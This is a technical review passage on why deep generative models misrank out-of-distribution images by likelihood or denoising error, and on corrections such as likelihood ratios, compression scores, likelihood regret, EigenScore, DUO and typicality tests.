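The last term is −0.5 for the training data and about −0.03 for data from $N(0,0.25)$. The narrower data therefore score about 0.47 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) higher per dimension than the training data. Across 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is 1,440 nats. The total for a random training example has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so almost every example from the narrower data scores higher than almost every training example, and the AUROC is practically zero. Even with a single dimension, it is only 0.16.

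The model in this example has no flaw. The narrow data lie close to the peak of its density, outside the typical set, which contains nearly all of the model's own samples. If the model has instead learned $N(0,0.25)$, data from $N(0,4)$ lose 7.5 nats per dimension and are easy to detect, which matches the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

A more general formula, which Kim and Yoon take from work by Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem, does not depend on Gaussians. Let $P$ be the distribution of the normal data, $Q$ that of the anomalies and $P_\theta$ the model, and let $H$ stand for entropy, which is high for varied, unpredictable data. Then

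$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

For a perfect model the second divergence is zero, so the anomalies have the higher average likelihood whenever their entropy is lower than the normal data's by more than $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$. In the Gaussian example, their entropy is lower by 1.39 nats and the divergence is 0.92 nats, which gives the same difference of 0.47 nats.

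For real images, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log density of the constant-volume flow by a quadratic around the mean image, which is nearly the same in the two datasets. They put in the measured variances of the three colour channels, 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and obtained a predicted lead for SVHN of

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

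where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow's noise and the $\alpha$ terms depend on its weights. The squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN will lead whatever the training arrives at. They call the approximation crude, but it passed a simple test. Shifting all pixel values towards mid-grey reduces their variance, and this raised the likelihood of both datasets.

### Simple inputs and compressed length

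*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez et al., 2019) attributes the effect to complexity instead. It ranks a dozen datasets by their likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, just below colourful photographs with busy backgrounds.

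To vary complexity directly, they took images of random noise, replaced square blocks of pixels with their averages, and scaled the result back to full size. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size, from single pixels up to one block covering the whole image. But averaging $k \times k$ independent pixels also divides their variance by $k^2$, so the variance explanation predicts the same rise, and the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of variance.

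*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) includes two test sets in which a single pixel has the same mean and variance. In one, every pixel value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 255. In the other, each image has one such random value per colour channel, repeated across the whole image. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 9.38 bits per dimension for the noise and only 0.76 for the plain images. A formula that uses only the variance of individual pixels can't produce this difference, so it must come from the way pixels vary together.

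Compressed file size roughly measures that structure. Serrà and colleagues recorded each image's losslessly compressed length $L(x)$ in bits per dimension. Its correlation with the log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and stronger than −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Although the models were trained on specific image datasets, their likelihoods ranked the test datasets in nearly the same order as a general-purpose compressor would.

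### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows for the mechanism. Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into a part $x_{\mathrm{id}}$, which it leaves alone, and a part $x_{\mathrm{change}}$, which it transforms with the help of a neural network that receives only $x_{\mathrm{id}}$:

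$$y_{\mathrm{change}} = \big(x_{\mathrm{change}} + t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The layer adds the sum of the entries of $s$ to the log-likelihood, so training favors large values of $s$. But a large $s$ also magnifies the value in the bracket, and large outputs are improbable under the Gaussian noise distribution. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood overall only when $-t$ is a good prediction of the pixels in $x_{\mathrm{change}}$. An image gets a high likelihood if half of its pixels are easy to predict from the other half.

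In the usual design, the two halves alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the network can predict a hidden pixel from the pixels around it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on images of clothing and then gave it a handwritten digit. The model predicted the hidden pixels well on both, and $s$ was largest in the background and in large patches of one colour. Copying a neighbour's colour is a good way to predict a hidden pixel in any smooth image, regardless of what the image shows.

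Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious shortcut, in which earlier layers store information about one half of an image in the other half. When the images were split into top and bottom halves, the first layer could not predict the hidden half, but later layers could use the stored information to do so, even for digits. The researchers then made both shortcuts harder by adding a narrow bottleneck to the prediction network. A flow trained on clothing now gave digits lower likelihood than clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed about the same. On celebrity photographs (the CelebA dataset), the bottleneck improved the ranking, but house numbers still received slightly higher likelihood than the faces.

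They conclude that a flow's inductive bias, the set of solutions its architecture and training make easy to reach, matters more here than the training objective. A short proof supports this. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of outliers outside that set, we can construct a second density by leaving the first unchanged in tiny balls around the training points and moving probability from everywhere else to small regions around the outliers. The outliers can then have any density, but the likelihood of the training data doesn't change, so both models have the same training loss.

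### Where the accounts agree and compete

The variance, complexity and inductive-bias accounts explain much of the same evidence. Large smooth areas reduce an image's entropy, compress to a few bits and make pixels easy to predict from their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues say their mechanism explains why likelihood correlates with complexity.

The explanations differ on whether a better model would help. In the Gaussian example, the model is perfect and the detector still fails. There, however, the narrow data lie well inside the training distribution, while house numbers may lie outside the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. If they do, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, and their high likelihood would come from an imperfect model spreading probability over smooth images in general.

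The bottleneck experiment favours this second view, at least for clothing and digits. The entropies of the two datasets and the fit to clothing did not change, so only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P_\theta)$ in the formula above can have changed the order. The flow that Kim and Yoon used, which has no coupling layers, also ranked this pair correctly in most cases (AUROC 0.880), although they had enlarged the images and copied the grey values into three colour channels. On photographs and house numbers it failed as badly as the others. Low entropy gives simple images an advantage, and the architecture affects whether that advantage is large enough to reverse the order.

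The shape of the noise distribution also matters. A flow has to transform a single Gaussian into the shape of the data, which may form separate clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained a flow on two clusters in a plane. With a single Gaussian as the noise distribution, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training distribution and −4.87 for points between the clusters. Switching to a noise distribution with two clusters lowered the second average to −40.11. The same change roughly doubled the negative log-likelihood of digits under a Glow model trained on trousers and sneakers. However, models with a single Gaussian still gave digits comparatively high likelihood after training on trousers alone or sneakers alone, so the mismatch in shape can't be the whole cause.

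### Dividing out the background

If generic structure dominates the likelihood, a second model of that structure could cancel it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ that are independent of each other. They train one model $p_\theta$ on the normal data and a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ on copies in which random changes to usually 10–20% of the values have destroyed most of the meaning. The score is

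$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

and a low value indicates an anomaly. The approximation holds if both models fit the background equally well.

With an improved version of PixelCNN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A harder test used short stretches of bacterial DNA, with classes discovered after 2016 as the anomalies. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases, a crude statistic that unrelated bacteria can share. The ratio reduced this dependence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues used other outlier data, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, to choose the rate of random changes, though they report that simulated outliers can be used instead.

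How well the method works also depends on the type of model. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.265. They suggest that the VAE's bottleneck smooths out the background, which leaves little contrast between the two models.

### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using the compressor as one. Their score, for which high values indicate an anomaly, is

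$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an input implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so $S$ is also a likelihood ratio, with a background model meant for all images. Suppose a house number costs 2.4 bits under the flow and 1.9 under the compressor, while a photograph costs 3.5 and 3.6. The likelihood alone ranks the house number as more normal, but the scores are 0.5 and −0.1, which reverses the order.

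For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.024 to 1.000 on images of a single colour. It helped much less with anomalies as complex as the training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from other categories, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with the improved PixelCNN. On TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, the AUROC with the improved PixelCNN fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

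The correction was too large for the VAE of Xiao and colleagues. Likelihood alone had detected random noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but after the subtraction the AUROC fell to 0.032. A VAE's likelihoods vary less between datasets than a flow's do. The noise was 1.86 bits per dimension less likely than the photographs under the VAE, compared with 5.33 under Glow. The noise's much greater compressed length outweighed this smaller difference.

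### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed a score specifically for VAEs. Let $\mathcal{L}(x; q)$ be the evidence lower bound for an input when the code follows the distribution $q$ and the decoder stays fixed. The encoder proposes one distribution, $q_{\mathrm{enc}}$. A short optimization then finds the distribution that suits this particular input best, and the likelihood regret is the improvement:

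$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_q \mathcal{L}(x; q) - \mathcal{L}(x; q_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Both terms are lower bounds on the same $\log p(x)$, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves only the difference between their gaps. The regret therefore measures how badly the encoder handles an input rather than how probable the input is, so an image no longer gets a normal score merely for being simple.

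With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC rose from 0.193 to 0.875 on SVHN and from 0.258 to 0.974 on single-colour images, and it stayed at 0.994 on noise. It reached only 0.714 on celebrity faces and 0.691 on LSUN scene photographs. Xiao and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the images' similar texture. The bottleneck is essential because when the optimization could also adjust the decoder, it fitted any input well, and the AUROC on SVHN dropped to 0.195. The method also adds up to 0.3 seconds of computation per image and needs an encoder, which flows and autoregressive models don't have.

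### Training on outliers

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of what it should reject. In its basic form, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{normal}}[\log p(x)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}[\log p(x')]$$

where $\gamma > 0$ sets the weight of the outliers. Because the second term can grow without limit, a practical version needs some cap on it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a method of this type under the name outlier exposure, and Nalisnick and colleagues credit it with reducing the CIFAR-10 and SVHN problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flow learned to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from faces, and clothing from digits, in either direction. Flows thus have the capacity to tell these images apart, and ordinary training doesn't make them use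 it.

But the objective constrains the model only where there are outlier examples to train on. The proof about moving probability also applies here, since a model can satisfy both terms and still give high density to a third kind of image. Ren and colleagues found a similar limit with a classifier trained to distinguish pictures of clothing from randomly altered copies. Its AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.455, worse than guessing.

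### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon's method, published in February 2026, works on the entropy term directly. In a first experiment they added Gaussian noise to the house numbers only. As the noise grew, the AUROC under Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or on faces climbed to nearly 1, because noise raises entropy and lowers likelihood. A working detector can't do this, since it doesn't know which inputs are anomalies. Their method, called SPEM, therefore adds more noise to inputs that look less like the training data:

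$$x' = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N\big(0,\, ((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big)$$

A separate network, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, converts each image into a list of features. The number $\lambda$ is the cosine similarity between the input's features and those of the most similar training image, and $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of noise. The flow then scores $x'$ by its likelihood, without retraining.

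The table shows the AUROC for six of the ten dataset pairs they tested, all with the same flow. The last column uses only $\lambda$, without the flow.

| Normal data / anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity score | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
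| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 0.446 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.183 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.341 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older corrections help when the anomalies are simpler than the normal data but can make detection much worse when they are not. With digits as the normal data, plain likelihood detected clothing almost perfectly, but both corrections lowered the AUROC below 0.5. SPEM avoids this, but similarity alone did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. Kim and Yoon also tried giving the flow only the noise, without the image, and this worked about as well as the full method. The flow in that version can only measure how much noise it received, which is an indirect measure of $\lambda$.

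Noise based on a poor similarity measure made a good detector much worse in a test that the paper offers as a case where the flow contributes something. The test replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated normal from abnormal images only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76, and SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82. The normal images were house numbers, for which the unmodified likelihood already reaches 0.995 or more against the same anomalies.

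### Why tables of data rarely show the effect

Most of this evidence comes from images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in a standard benchmark, where each example is a row of measurements or categories. The flow's plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465).

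Yeast doesn't count as an instance of the paradox because the definition is relative. It requires that most competing detectors beat the flow, and that each one that does so leads by more than a set margin. On yeast, 7 of 13 competitors beat the flow, one of them by only 0.0002, and 8 of 13 scored below 0.5. The definition is lenient, since a single competitor with a tiny lead is enough to rule the paradox out. The conclusion doesn't depend on this leniency, however, because no competitor led the flow by more than 0.17 on any of the 47 datasets.

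Kim and colleagues give two reasons. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and a disadvantage in each dimension adds up to less over 100 dimensions than over 3,072. When they reduced images to fewer components, the AUROC for faces against house numbers rose from 0.121 with 1,024 components to 0.471 with 30. That is still below 0.5, and the Gaussian example reverses the order even in one dimension, so having fewer dimensions reduces the failure but doesn't prevent it. There was also no reversal on one table with 1,555 columns, where the AUROC was 0.875.

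Kim and colleagues' other reason is that columns in a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. They estimated the number of independent directions in which each dataset varies, as a share of its dimensions. The share was at most 2% for the four image datasets they compared, and between 39% and 81% for the four tables they list. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' account, since a flow can't predict blood pressure from a postcode as easily as it can predict a pixel from its neighbour. Kim and colleagues left out raw genomic data, which would be a harder test of both reasons because it has tens of thousands of columns and strong correlations.

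Features computed by another neural network behave more like tabular data than like pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 such features per image, and the AUROC was close to 1 with faces or house numbers as the normal data. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it was only 0.73, but the ranking was no longer reversed. On features computed from text, Kim and colleagues' flow usually outperformed the other deep detectors, but its AUROC was only 0.759 on news articles, 0.619 on Amazon reviews and 0.501 on film reviews, the last no better than guessing.

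## When a diffusion model denoises unfamiliar inputs more accurately

A diffusion model can also detect anomalies without a likelihood, from its error in removing noise. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022), by Mark Graham and colleagues, proposed this to avoid having to choose a code size, which makes autoencoders hard to tune. An engineer can instead adjust the amount of noise after training.

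The simplest version of the score uses the squared error after a single denoising step. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) applies it to satellite images, on the usual assumption that the error is larger for unfamiliar data. *Beyond Penalization* uses the same kind of error to recognize unfamiliar actions in reinforcement learning.

But Javid and colleagues proved that anomalies can have the lower error even when the denoiser is perfect.

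### The two parts of the error gap

Let $p$ be the distribution of the normal data and $q$ that of the anomalies, and fix the amount of noise. The best possible denoiser for normal data, $D_p$, returns the average of the clean inputs that could lie behind a noisy one, and $D_q$ does the same for anomalies. Write $R(D; q)$ for the mean squared error of a denoiser $D$ on data from $q$. The gap between the two kinds of data is then

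$$R(D_p;q) - R(D_p;p) = \big[R(D_q;q) - R(D_p;p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\|D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\|^2\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy input. A detector based on this error needs the left side to be positive. The bracket compares how hard each kind of data is to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser, and it is negative if the anomalies are easier. The last term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on the anomalies, and it can never be negative. The order reverses whenever the anomalies' advantage in the bracket is larger than this extra error.

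This follows because $D_q(x_t)$ is the mean of the clean anomalies that could have produced $x_t$. Any other output has a larger expected squared error, by an amount equal to its squared distance from that mean.

The distributions from the Gaussian example for likelihood show how this works. The normal data follow $N(0,4)$, the anomalies follow $N(0,0.25)$, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for the normal data multiplies the noisy value by $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. For a clean input $x$ with noise $\epsilon$, it misses by $0.2x - 0.8\epsilon$, so the mean squared error at that input is

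$$s(x) = 0.04x^2 + 0.64$$

The average of $x^2$ is 4 for the normal data and 0.25 for the anomalies, so their mean errors are 0.80 and 0.65. The ideal denoiser for the anomalies multiplies by 0.2 and has a mean error of 0.20, so the bracket is $0.20 - 0.80 = -0.60$. The two denoisers' outputs differ by $0.6x_t$, and $x_t^2$ averages 1.25 on noisy anomalies, so the extra error is $0.36 \times 1.25 = 0.45$. The sum is −0.15, which equals the difference between the two mean errors, $0.65 - 0.80$.

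This score grows with $x^2$, so it ranks inputs by their distance from zero, exactly as likelihood does, and gives the same AUROC of 0.16. Changing the amount of noise doesn't help, because the error grows with $x^2$ at every noise level. Better training doesn't help either, because it brings a real denoiser closer to the ideal one, which produces the reversal. Javid and colleagues show that the same reversal happens for any two Gaussians centred on zero if the anomalies vary less than the normal data in at least one direction and no more in any other.

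*EigenScore*, released as a preprint in 2025, states the opposite, that the error of a denoiser trained on normal data is guaranteed to be larger on average for anomalies. The inequality behind this claim is correct, but it compares the errors of two denoisers on anomalies, where $D_p$ has a larger error than $D_q$ (0.65 against 0.20 in the example). A detector has only $D_p$, and needs its error to be larger on anomalies than on normal data. In the example, it is smaller on anomalies, at 0.65 against 0.80.

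### Two clusters and a point between them

An anomaly can also be easy to denoise because it lies between groups of normal data. Javid and colleagues study normal data on two parallel sheets, with anomalies on the plane halfway between them. Only the direction across the sheets matters, so a simpler version has normal inputs at −1 and 1 and an anomaly at 0. Heavy noise hides which normal value an input came from, so the denoiser returns something near their average, 0. This is almost correct for the anomaly and wrong for every normal input. Under light noise, the denoiser usually moves the input close to −1 or 1, so the anomaly again has the larger error.

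The table gives the averages for two noise strengths. The last two columns show the posterior variance, which is the spread of the normal inputs that could have produced a given noisy input.

| Standard deviation of noise | Error, normal | Error, anomaly | Posterior variance, normal | Posterior variance, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

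The posterior variance is higher for the anomaly in both rows, because a noisy version of 0 is more often ambiguous between −1 and 1. Javid and colleagues prove that in the two-sheet model the anomaly has the higher variance at every noise level, although the table shows that the difference becomes small under heavy noise. A detector could therefore measure the denoiser's uncertainty as well as its error.

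It would not help with the single Gaussian, however. There the posterior variance is 0.8 for every input, normal or not.

### House numbers again

In real data, the strongest reversals involve the same images on which likelihood failed. Javid and colleagues scored 12 pairs of datasets by denoising error alone and found an average AUROC of 0.704. With house numbers from SVHN as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.148 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for one trained on CIFAR-100. No other pair fell below 0.5, though CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was close, at 0.524.

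To check that their decomposition explains the two reversals, they trained a second denoiser on the house numbers and estimated each term. House numbers were easier to denoise than photographs, and the extra error from using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The terms summed to within 8.3% of the observed gap at all noise levels and within 1.3% at the lower ones, so imperfect training accounts for little of the reversal. This check requires a model of the anomalies, which a working detector doesn't have.

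The choice of distance also matters. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) describes the score of Graham and colleagues as a combination of squared error and LPIPS, a distance between features that another network extracts from the two images. When Javid and colleagues ran that method, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and 0.870 when CIFAR-100 was. The method also reconstructs each image in several steps, so the distance may not be the only reason for these results. But when the normal data was ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, a more varied set of photographs, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.208. Using the diffusion model's likelihood bound instead doesn't solve the problem. Its average AUROC over the 12 pairs was 0.584, and combining it with compressed file size gave 0.576.

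### Measuring the denoiser's uncertainty with EigenScore

EigenScore estimates the posterior variance in the directions where it is largest. For many pixels, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which describes how the possible clean images vary together. An identity published by Koichi Miyasawa in 1961 makes it computable from the denoiser alone. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to the input,

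$$\mathrm{Cov}_p[x \mid x_t] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D_p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

so the uncertainty is proportional to how strongly the output responds to small changes in the noisy input. In the single-Gaussian example, the derivative is 0.8 everywhere, which is why the posterior variance is constant.

The full matrix of derivatives is too large to compute for an image. EigenScore instead moves the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along a few random directions and records how the output changes. It makes these changes perpendicular to one another, uses them as the next directions, and repeats until they settle on the directions of greatest uncertainty. It adds the three largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along those directions, and averages the sum over 20 draws of noise. It then standardizes this average at each noise level, using the mean and spread from the training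 data, and adds the results across noise levels.

The preprint reports an average AUROC of 0.869 on the 12 pairs. But *EigenScore* tuned the noise levels and averaging method separately for each pair, using validation images that included the anomalies. With the same settings for every pair, the average was 0.834, compared with 0.652 for squared error at the same noise levels. The preprint claimed an improvement of up to 5% over the best earlier method, which the abstract of the version published in 2026 reduces to 2%.

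### Looking inside the network with DUO

DUO, the method of Javid and colleagues, keeps the denoising error and adds a measure of sensitivity from an intermediate layer. They argue that later layers can suppress a response that is still visible in earlier ones. Sensitivity can also contain information that the features don't. For example, suppose a layer computes $\phi(x) = x$ for normal inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and $\phi(x) = 2(x-2)$ for anomalies spread evenly over [2, 2.5]. The feature is spread evenly over [0, 1] in both cases, so its value can't separate normal inputs from anomalies. Its slope can, because it is 1 for every normal input and 2 for every anomaly.

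For each test image, DUO adds noise and shifts the noisy image by 0.1 forwards and backwards along 32 random directions. It records how the chosen layer's features change and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the matrix that summarizes those changes. It does this at three noise levels. After standardizing the sensitivity $z_J$ and the denoising error $z_R$ on normal images, it combines them:

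$$S(x) = \gamma z_R(x) + (1-\gamma) z_J(x)$$

DUO has to choose the layer and the weight $\gamma$ using only normal data, so it rotates normal images or turns them upside down and uses the results as stand-ins for anomalies. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals, and derives $\gamma$ from how strongly the alterations affect each score. The weight on the denoising error was 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA. DUO uses the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least relative to its mean across normal images.

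The table shows AUROC values from Javid and colleagues for seven of the 12 pairs.

| Normal data / anomalies | Denoising error alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
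| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

Sensitivity corrects the reversals on house numbers, and the combination has the best average. But a fixed weight can't suit every anomaly, and the type of anomaly isn't known in advance. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the denoising error makes DUO worse at detecting house numbers, but on faces the denoising error alone does better than DUO.

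DUO did well on larger images. With human faces as the normal data, it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on both animal faces and microscope images. With ImageNet as the normal data, it reached 0.952 on house numbers and 0.813 on pictures of textures.

Javid and colleagues also chose the layer and noise levels using one set of real anomalies, which raised the average from 0.897 to 0.920. They take this as a sign that the choice of layer and noise level leaves room for improvement. The largest gain, from 0.544 to 0.769, was on CIFAR-100 against faces. The anomalies used to choose the settings were CelebA faces, so this gain depends on knowing what kind of anomaly to expect.

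### Narrow behaviour within a broader set

Javid and colleagues also ran a smaller test on recorded movements of simulated robots instead of images. They used diffusion models trained to plan such movements and checked whether DUO could recognize recordings of a different quality. DUO detected random movements easily, with an AUROC of at least 0.997 for every model. It failed when the normal data were "medium-replay" recordings, which a controller produced while still learning, and the anomalies were "medium" recordings from a moderately skilled controller. In that case, the AUROC for the three robots was 0.513, 0.579 and 0.516.

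Javid and colleagues explain that the medium recordings resemble a part of the medium-replay data. When the medium recordings were treated as normal instead, the AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.991. As with photographs and house numbers, the narrower kind of data is hard to detect inside the broader one, but here the combined score in the harder direction is close to guessing rather than reversed.

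### Running cost and optimized inputs

DUO runs the network 197 times per image, using 192 runs to measure sensitivity (32 directions × two shifts × three noise levels) and five to measure the denoising error. This takes 0.28 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore, which uses 7,000 runs, and 3.62 seconds for the method of Graham and colleagues, which uses 350.

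Neither Javid and colleagues nor *EigenScore* tested inputs that an optimizer had altered to get a normal score. On the related task of detecting AI-generated images, *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found reconstruction-based detectors highly vulnerable to small changes chosen by following the detector's gradients. DUO computes its score from differentiable network features, so an attacker with access to the network could try the same approach. The only alterations DUO uses to choose its layer and weight are rotations and flips, which don't show how well the score would withstand such an attack.

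## High density, typical sets and the limits of any single score

A generative model hardly ever produces the inputs to which it assigns the highest density. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the probability that a sample falls in a region depends on both the region's volume and its density. In high dimensions, differences in volume can outweigh enormous differences in density.

Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log density is

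$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

For a random sample, $\|x\|^2$ averages 3,072, so samples lie about 55 units from the centre, and this distance varies by only about 0.7. The last term is zero at the centre and about −1,536 for a sample, so the log density is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre. But a ball around the centre that reaches the samples has $2^{3072}$ times the volume of a ball around the centre with half its radius, while the density in the small ball is at most $e^{1536} \approx 2^{2216}$ times the lowest density in the large one. The small ball therefore holds at most $2^{-856}$ of the large ball's probability.

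The typical set consists of the inputs whose log density is close to the average for the distribution's own samples. For this Gaussian, it is a thin shell with a radius of about 55. The shell contains nearly all the probability, although no point in it has an especially high density. If the centre of the Gaussian is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the samples look like noise.

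### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to check whether inputs belong to the typical set instead of whether their density is high. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out normal data and take the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$.

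The absolute value makes the test two-sided, so it also rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high. For a single input under the Gaussian above, $\hat\epsilon$ equals $\frac{1}{2}\big|\|x\|^2 - 3072\big|$. This is below about 100 for 99% of samples but 1,536 at the centre, so the test rejects the point that an ordinary likelihood detector ranks as most normal.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive, because averaging $M$ independent values divides their random variation by $\sqrt{M}$. The table shows the share of batches that the test flagged. The test also flagged up to 5% of normal batches.

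| Model and training data | Anomalies | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (printed letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

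The test failed on the letters because PixelCNN gave them almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing. A different test, which also used the images, flagged every batch of 10 letters but only 27% of the batches of 10 digits. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than the average for unseen faces was, so no threshold could work. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

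In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) object that the test gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to a single input. It also assumes that a batch is either entirely normal or entirely abnormal. A system that has to judge each output separately can't rely on batches.

### Typical in which respect?

The argument for using the typical set is that it is small and contains nearly all the probability. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that other sets fit this description equally well. Their example is a long list of independent zeros and ones, where each entry has a 75% chance of being one. The most probable list is all ones, but the typical set contains only lists with about 75% ones. If the list of all ones replaces any one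 of those lists, the new set has the same size and slightly more probability. A detector based on the new set would accept the list of all ones and reject the list it replaced, which is as arbitrary as accepting the replaced list and rejecting the list of all ones.

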